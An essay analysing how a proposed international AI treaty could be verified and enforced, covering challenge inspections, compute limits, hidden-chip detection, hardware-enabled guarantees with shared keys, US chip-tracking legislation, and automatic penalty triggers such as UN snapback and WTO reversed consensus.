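No state has used the right to request a challenge inspection, despite many suspected violations. By 2020 researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). In official reports since 2018, the United States has also accused Iran and Russia of breaches, but it has not asked to inspect a site.

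The most likely explanation is that the accuser takes most of the risk. It has to accuse another government formally, and its choice of site may reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because five days was long enough to remove the evidence, the accused comes close to being officially cleared. The accused can also respond with an inspection request of its own. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and if it did, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

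In Syria, governments could also investigate through the OPCW's fact-finding mission and the later teams that named the attackers. The longer the right to request a challenge inspection goes unused, the more dramatic the first request would be, which gives diplomats another reason to try a less confrontational option.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as defenders of these inspections sometimes argue, but it did not deter Syria. A record without any challenge inspections can't show that the threat works, because the record would look the same if no state dared to request one.

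The INF Treaty suggests a better design. It gave each side a quota of short-notice visits, and each made visits every year without accusing the other of anything. New START had a similar quota of 18 visits a year, and the two sides carried out more than 300 before the visits stopped. If MIRI turned its cap of 20 into such a quota, a Chinese team could visit a data centre in Texas without causing a crisis. The quota should probably rise with the number of sites, though, since 20 visits would cover a much larger share of them in a country with 50 large data centres than in one with 500.

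### How the United States limited inspections at home

A state can accept strict inspection in a treaty and then weaken it in its own law. The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. One prohibited sending any sample that inspectors took in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Another required a criminal search warrant, supported by probable cause, when the owner of private premises objected to a challenge inspection.

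Congress then wrote the rule on samples into the *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998) and added a larger exemption. Under title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility" in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. The same chapter makes it unlawful for anyone, including the company being inspected, to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection.

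The convention contains no such right. It lets a state limit what inspectors see to protect secrets, and it allows for constitutional limits on searches, but a state may not use either to hide a breach. States usually exempt themselves from part of a treaty through reservations, but the convention forbids reservations to its articles, so Congress used domestic law instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported supporters' view that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the treaty's basic premises. It also warned that the American exemptions might give other countries an excuse to do the same. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to block one.

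These exemptions would do more damage in an AI treaty. The "samples" would be computer logs, code or parts of a model, and other governments would have little reason to trust an analysis that could be done only on American machines. A president could also call almost any frontier data centre a matter of national security, since armed forces use the same models as everyone else. Drafters could require each state to submit its implementing law for review before the treaty takes effect for that state. They could also treat a legal power to refuse inspectors as a forbidden reservation, so that a president who still refused them would be openly breaking the treaty.

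### What the inspectors would look at

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared facility and register its location and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. The party must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but inspectors, cameras and instruments, eventually including some inside the chips, would monitor them continuously. If the inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

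Under Article IV, before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the party submits all the training code, gives supervised access to all the data and estimates the total FLOP. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would itself raise suspicion that somebody had done forbidden research. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

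Finally, the draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where people who used to do restricted work are now employed, and auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and think that only hundreds are critical, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of them. Article X also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

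The same rules about staff would probably reveal more about American developers than about Chinese ones. An American engineer who suspects a secret training run can talk to a newspaper and hire a lawyer, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk an espionage trial despite any protections in Article X. Beijing could object that other countries would use asylum for whistleblowers to recruit its best researchers.

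### How much training could escape inspection

The limit of 16 chips is meant to leave too little unmonitored computing power for a forbidden run. MIRI's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are banned.

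In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Scher and colleagues account for this by assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed. They also assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for its official rating, so their result is the same as for chips running at full speed with 16-bit numbers. A developer who used 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of the maximum speed, which is fairly typical for large runs, would take about two and a half times as long.

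Either way, an owner who keeps to 16 chips can do little with them. The greater danger is a state that hides many more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how likely such a state would be to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the limits were lowered. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large and distinctive cooling plants. But a site with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling found on a hospital or supermarket.

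| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 990 trillion operations a second each | Time at 400 trillion a second each | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Fits in a small room |
| 100 | 4 months | 9½ months | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 weeks | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | Usually detectable, unless somebody hides it well |

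A thousand hidden chips could finish a forbidden run in two to four weeks. At the faster rate, ten thousand could finish one in under 36 hours, which is how long MIRI's draft gives an accused state just to acknowledge a complaint. Enough chips are unaccounted for to make this possible. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which public data link 15.7 million to an owner. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

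The figure of 10,000 chips is an uncertain limit on detection because it comes from a single public study. In that study's very small sample, a program that scanned satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, and a disgruntled worker might reveal a site that satellites miss. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide even 100,000 chips if it tried hard enough.

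A higher limit would be much easier to police. Of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand hidden H100s would need between three and eight years to reach that, so inspectors could concentrate on sites big enough to see from space. But the higher limit would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's does, and MIRI set its limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

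Better algorithms would weaken these limits at an uncertain rate, but Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that 16 chips now take two years to produce would take them eight months after one year of progress, and nine days after four. To keep pace, the treaty would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years, and inspectors would soon have to search for gaming computers.

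The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the reduction expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Either country can therefore block a lasting reduction and let the limits grow weaker every year, though neither can raise them alone.

### What inspectors could do today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check on large AI projects. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States could start using the first three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picked loyal staff.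 A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers had done much more research and testing.

The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the total that MIRI would ban. Even if all six methods worked as intended, they could miss a quick run on a thousand chips.

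Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluding that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others after heavy investment in new equipment. Still, according to both studies, the stronger checks would need equipment that nobody has yet installed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgment by Brundage and others that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive tests on chips and a continuous watch for deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, in which an auditor directs a live video tour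 of a data centre to confirm that exported chips are where they should be, though the tour can't show what the chips are computing. American export officials could try this long before any treaty existed.

The hardest task at a known site is still working out what the chips are computing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) called research on this problem early-stage and said, "We're not totally sure what to do". If a treaty took effect now, its parties could count the chips at large, known sites with some confidence. To find out what those chips were doing, they would have to rely on resident inspectors and informants, and switch the machines off where doubts remained.

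### Trade secrets and military secrets

Governments and companies are likely to object most to what inspectors might learn. Training code contains methods that developers have spent fortunes on, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Military data centres also hold secrets unrelated to training AI.

The worry has a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A register of data centres would also give attackers a list of targets. Scher and colleagues even see this as an advantage, because other states could more easily disable chips in declared facilities if a party kept violating the agreement.

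The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the problem through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not violate the treaty. An AI treaty could not simply let the host log off its computers, because inspectors would come to a data centre to check them, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant usually don't need to.

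Another of the convention's rules would transfer better. The host can insist that inspectors test samples only for listed chemicals and their traces, so the laboratory learns little beyond whether a banned substance is present. AI inspections might work in a similar way. A developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts on a small set of computers that both sides guarded. The computers would show only whether the results matched the record, and no foreign official would read the code.

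Researchers are also working on ways to check the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster at its link to the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes but does not disclose its contents. Inspectors could use these codes to confirm later that a developer had shown them the real data. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, which would matter a great deal between Washington and Beijing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

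A monitoring device that reads the traffic between chips could also be used to steal it. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet such devices thoroughly and would limit monitoring to large projects.

MIRI's safeguards are simpler. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the system logs their access to the data. But they can study the training code, and nothing can stop them from remembering ideas from it, including the efficient training methods that the treaty is meant to keep from spreading.

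For now the objection is strong, because the checks that reveal the fewest secrets are also the least ready. It weakens somewhat if the treaty works, since nobody could lawfully use a rival's best methods in a very large run. But if the treaty collapsed, the secrets would regain their full value, and the United States, as the leader, would probably have given away more of them. The safest order is to start by counting chips and measuring power at known sites, and to inspect code only after the method of rerunning samples has survived serious attempts to cheat it. Inspectors would then know less about permitted runs in the first few years.

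### The unequal terms in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty has the United States and China inspect each other, much as in the INF Treaty. Its treatment of other countries is closer to the NPT, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the world. A French company would therefore need permission from both governments, while France would have no say over a run in California or Shanghai. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and gives the company no way to appeal it.

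The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two countries also interview the researchers and supply the auditors. Smaller developers in third countries therefore have the most reason to fear for their trade secrets, because they would have to show their code to the governments of their two strongest competitors.

Article VII also allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sites that matter for national security. On paper, the rule applies to every party, but only the United States and China can veto the technical body's decisions, so only they could insist on lighter treatment for their own military data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different procedures might hurt the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

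They defend the two powers' leading role by arguing that each will want to check the other with its own people. Third countries would benefit too, because each power's inspectors have every reason to catch the other power cheating. But this argument doesn't explain why the two governments should also control training in France. In the version on the book's website, the treaty agency's own staff review training runs, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond or ask for more time within 30 days. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation. If the two powers insisted on their own inspectors as well, a drafter could limit each power's inspectors to the other's territory and leave the rest of the world to the agency.

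If the United States or China stayed out of the treaty, inspectors would have no right to enter that country's data centres, and the parties would have to rely on satellites, chip sales records, defectors and spies. The parties could still inspect one another and any data centres that the absent country's companies ran on their territory.

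## Building the limits into AI chips

Inspections and votes mostly work after a breach, whereas a limit built into the chips could prevent one. Chips that stopped any run once it had used 10²⁴ FLOP would do so for American and Chinese owners alike, however their governments voted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that such limits could work even against terrorists who don't care about punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

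Features like this, built into a chip or data centre to report or limit what the chip does, are called hardware mechanisms. Their weakness is as much political as technical, because someone has to be able to update the limit, and any party that can do so alone can also lift it for itself.

### What chips could report or prevent

Most of the proposals rely on cryptographic keys. A key is a secret number that its holder can use to sign a message, so that others can check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory.

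A chip can use its key to show roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a landmark in Singapore would show that the chip was not in China. If the round trip took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, which includes Guangzhou, so the landmark could not rule out China.

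A slow reply proves very little, because an owner can always add delay, so the rule must treat an unproven location as a failure. An owner with a private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is if the checker has assumed ordinary internet speeds. An owner who takes over a landmark can fake the result entirely. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

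Even so, a signed reply is harder to fake than a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Location checks are also cheap, at an estimated cost in the same study of under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The checks don't work on chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

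A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is doing, so other proposals call for counting its operations. A separate meter on each chip isn't enough. If 1,000 chips each contribute 10²¹ FLOP to one model, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, but each meter shows only 10²¹. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. The next chip would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on. At the end, the developer could show inspectors only a summary, such as "less than 10²⁴ FLOP", without revealing the code.

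Receipts could also help to show that a data centre did not carry out a secret training run. If it can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month and its signed reports account for all of that capacity, including idle time, it had none left for a secret run. The H100 can already sign reports about the software it is running, a feature that Nvidia built for customers who don't trust their cloud provider. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this feature did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training runs use thousands.

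Other mechanisms would stop a chip rather than report on it. A chip with an expiring licence would need a new signed permission every few months, and would slow down or stop without one. In one design, thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence and control a circuit the chip needs, so disabling a few blocks would not unlock the rest of the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes tying permission to location, so that a new chip would work only if it could securely prove where it was.

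Another mechanism would limit the links between chips. Chips in an approved group could exchange data freely, but their connection to any chip outside the group would run at less than one gigabyte a second, too slow for the usual way of training large models. This looks like the least promising of the mechanisms. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and nobody has worked out a speed limit that would stop frontier training without also restricting scientific supercomputers.

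### A programmable guarantee

Petrie and colleagues would combine most of these functions in one device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their three-part study. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and check everything going in or out. A sealed enclosure would surround both. If someone tried to break in, sensors would wipe the keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The sensors would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could set them off remotely.

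The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, who imagined chips that enforced agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no government would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is not currently feasible. A chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system means to repair or exploit them. Early versions would also need occasional physical inspections, so inspectors would have to know where the chips are.

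No finished flexHEG exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several ways to build one, including adding parts to existing hardware, changing only the firmware (a chip's built-in software), and using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. Using the network card would be the quickest way to start, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a strong enclosure.

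| Mechanism | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | A rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia's own tracking software |
| Signed report of the workload | A commercial feature of the H100, too limited for a whole frontier training run |
| Usage meter | Counters that Nvidia designed for debugging, but no tamper-resistant prototype |
| Expiring licence | Designs for AI chips. Intel has sold processor features by licence |
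| Limit on linking chips | A design only |
| Shared approval of large training runs | A concept with no prototype |
| Complete flexHEG | A design, with some open-source security components that it could use |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even at the shortest, that is five and a half years. If efficiency triples every year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 400 in that time. A limit designed today would therefore have to be easy to tighten, and the procedure for tightening it depends on who holds the keys.

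### Who holds the keys

A chip accepts new firmware only if it is signed with the right key. For Nvidia's chips, Nvidia holds that key, and it is subject to American law. If a treaty left the key with Nvidia, the US government could order the company to sign an update that removed the limits from American chips.

The usual solution is to share control among *n* key-holding states, at least *k* of which must sign before chips accept a new rule or a renewed licence. If *k* is at least two, no state can free its own chips alone. But if chips stop without a renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 states can stop them all by refusing to sign.

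Suppose the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil each hold one key, and changing the rules requires the same number of signatures as renewing every chip's licence.

| Signatures needed | Other states the US needs to free its chips | States that can stop every chip by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

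If four of the five countries must sign, the United States would need three other governments to agree before it could remove the limits on its chips, which is a strong restraint. But India and Brazil could together shut down every AI chip in the other three countries by not signing. Requiring more signatures makes the limits harder to escape, but it also means that fewer countries are needed to threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

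States that blocked licence renewals to extract concessions would lose the use of their own chips too, which should discourage them. That protection fails if they have secretly found a way around the locks, or if each chip has its own licence. If each renewal needed three signatures, for example, the United States, China and India could keep renewing their own licences and let those of Britain and Brazil lapse, because those two could not get a third signature.

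Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reduce the problem by separating the decision to change the rules from the decision to prolong them. Every key-holder would have to sign a change, but a majority could prolong the existing rules when the key-holders disagreed. In the five-state example, no state could loosen the limits without the other four, and shutting everything down would take three states. But with only three key-holders, two could still threaten the third with a shutdown.

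A treaty could go further and let any one state prolong the existing rules. This would make a shutdown almost impossible, but it would also let a state evade a stricter limit. If all five states agreed on one, the United States could install it in the data centres that inspectors visited and quietly prolong the old rules elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key inside a device that numbers its signatures, so that a state could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to later research.

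Aarne and Petrie's arrangement still lets the United States or China veto any tightening of the limits, as MIRI's council does. They think major states would insist on this veto, because a coalition with enough keys could otherwise slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival.

A different default would discourage states from using that veto. When a set of rules expired, the chips would fall back to a stricter baseline that allowed only small clusters and models already approved as safe. A state that refused to sign would then block frontier research everywhere, including at home. This would suit a ban like MIRI's, and hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models in the meantime. But a reliable baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the device.

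Aarne and Petrie themselves doubt that chips that enforce the rules are the best arrangement between two rivals. An honest state may need months to unlock such chips while a cheating rival pulls ahead, whereas with chips that only report what they do, it could drop its own restraint as soon as it caught the rival cheating. They think reporting alone would probably be more stable, unless a cheat could do decisive damage within hours. In their simple model, both sides keep to an agreement if they see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an open race, value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning by cheating first. But in a treaty meant to bind a superpower, reporting alone still leaves the problem of how to respond to a reported violation.

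### Trusting the chip itself

Shared keys offer little protection if one state builds the security mechanism alone. Its engineers could leave a back door, a hidden way past the protections, and such flaws are hard to find in a finished design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards.

Under one proposal, two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could trust the result as long as the two blocs did not conspire. Each bloc could also make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong.

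Inspectors would also test a random sample of chips from the factory. If they tested one chip in 1,000 and someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one bad chip. With 100 bad chips, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling gives some protection against a forbidden training run because the run needs many compromised chips, but stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take only one.

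A determined government with the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time could probably break into any enclosure. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive software on ordinary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues for a more modest standard, that tampering must leave traces an inspector can find. This still requires continued inspections, so chips could reduce the number of inspectors needed but not replace them.

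### Chips outside the system

The most immediate gap is the chips already in use, about 20 million frontier AI chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current hardware lacks these mechanisms and that engineers cannot add location checks to many older chips. The gap will last as long as those chips keep working. Newer training methods also let developers combine different kinds of hardware, so a cheat could use registered chips for part of a training run and old, unregistered ones for the rest.

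The monitored facilities that Scher and colleagues propose would at first depend on inspectors with physical access, because reports from the chips themselves can't yet be trusted.

China's own chips are another gap. A limit that Nvidia built into its products would not affect Huawei's Ascend processors, which are made in Chinese factories. If Bessent is right that China's chip industry is many years behind, the gap is small for now, but American export controls give Beijing a strong reason to catch up. A treaty would need to require the same mechanism in Chinese chips, and that would require foreign inspectors in Chinese factories.

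The United States could create a similar gap by making new chips without the guarantee processor, and would probably call them military chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to produce chips could leave the system gradually this way. This would take longer than ending inspections, because new chips take years to design, produce and install in large numbers. Monitors at the factories might also notice. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for them today, but Washington and Beijing are both spending heavily to build one.

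### American tracking and Chinese suspicion

The United States is close to requiring the simplest of these mechanisms, but only for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the department a year and lets it choose among methods that include location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. The objection is fair, but the department could choose unannounced audits.

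On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding the bill to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. The package would also bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The tracking requirement is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

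Nvidia's position has shifted. In March 2026 its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

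On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide total. It estimates a chip's location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

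China has objected to such features since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking chips but published no evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches and argued that they would help hackers. A year later, Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

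Beijing's worry is reasonable, even though it has an obvious interest in promoting its own chips. An off-switch under shared control and one under American control could use identical circuits and differ only in who holds the keys. The American bill is also one-sided, because it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, by far the largest national stock. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

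*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export controls could be a testing ground for methods that a later treaty might use. Money spent on enforcing the controls would certainly cover some of the engineering. But if Chinese officials first encounter location checks as an American tool against China, they may find it harder to accept the same checks in a treaty. The United States could reduce that risk by using the checks in its own data centres too and letting Chinese engineers examine the design.

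If the United States stayed out of a treaty, the parties could limit the chips they made or bought for themselves, but the world's largest concentration of AI chips would run without those limits unless the parties used their control over the supply of chipmaking machines. If China stayed out, the limits would apply to any foreign chips it could still buy, but not to the chips it made itself.

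## Making penalties start without a vote

A determined state can find some way to cheat even when chips are well protected, so a treaty still needs penalties. If the members have to vote for each penalty, a powerful state has many chances to block it. With an automatic trigger, the treaty names an event and its penalty in advance, and the penalty starts unless the members vote to stop it. To avoid the penalty, the accused state then has to win a vote, which is much harder than blocking one.

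Every trigger has an event, a body that certifies it, and a consequence. Baruch fixed his list of violations in advance, but his December 1946 text still sent serious ones to the Security Council for a decision. Later treaties have gone further toward making penalties automatic, and their record shows what a powerful state tries instead when it can no longer block the vote.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

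In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the European Union, and in return Security Council resolution 2231 suspended the UN's sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to reimpose them, so the negotiators agreed on a procedure, which diplomats call snapback, that could restore them without a vote. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council did not pass a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned (UN News, 2025).

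France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

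The result depended on which side needed to pass a resolution. Nine votes are just enough to pass one, so if the same nine members had voted to impose sanctions, only a Russian or Chinese veto could have stopped them. In this vote their vetoes were no help, because a veto can only defeat a resolution and Russia and China needed to pass one.

Sogol Edriss Abadi notes in workshop proceedings from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium that people commonly call this a "reverse veto". Its flaw is that France could have given notice alone and then vetoed the resolution that continued the relief, bringing back the sanctions against the wishes of the other 14 members. An AI treaty that copied the procedure exactly would let the United States or China punish anyone it liked. Letting a majority stop the penalty, with no veto over that vote, would be safer.

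Russia and China have never accepted that the sanctions returned. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they argue that the three European states had no standing to start the procedure, and that resolution 2231 expired as originally scheduled on 18 October 2025, permanently ending all the sanctions. Russia's delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Most other Council members consider the sanctions binding.

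Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they were able to keep the UN from supervising them. A committee of the Council's members oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus. In its first nine months, the committee held no meetings, and objections from Russia and China kept it from approving any of the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). The panel still had no members when the two countries vetoed the extension of its mandate in September 2026 (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

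The sanctions still had some effect. The European Union restored its own measures within days. The committee also received 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets, so some governments evidently thought they needed permission.

The United States had tried to start the same procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to do so. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and most of the world ignored the sanctions that the United States declared back in force. In both 2020 and 2025, opponents of the sanctions challenged the accuser's right to start the process. A drafter should therefore spell out who has that right, and whether a state keeps it after breaking its own promises.

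Snapback could penalize only Iran, which made it easy for the permanent members to accept. Its success is weak evidence of whether they would accept a similar trigger against themselves.

### Trade rulings that stood unless everyone rejected them

The United States did accept a reversed vote in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. Before 1995, under the older trade agreement, a ruling took effect only by consensus, so the loser could block it, as the European Community did with two rulings on its banana imports in 1993 and 1994. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. No winner has ever agreed. The same rule applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with tariffs.

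This system once helped change American policy within weeks. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union passed a regulation that would impose tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods five days after the WTO adopted a ruling against the United States. The WTO's appeal judges, the Appellate Body, ruled against the American tariffs in November 2003. Bush lifted them on 4 December, days before the WTO was due to adopt the ruling. He said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests that the European threat mattered.

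The reversed vote applied to adopting rulings but not to appointing judges, so any government could block an appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body. The body had seven members, who served four-year terms. Successive American administrations complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed deadlines, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear new appeals, which require three.

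A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. The United States did this in January 2023, after losing to China and others over a later set of steel tariffs. The European Union, China and dozens of other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

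### Oil that nobody had to share

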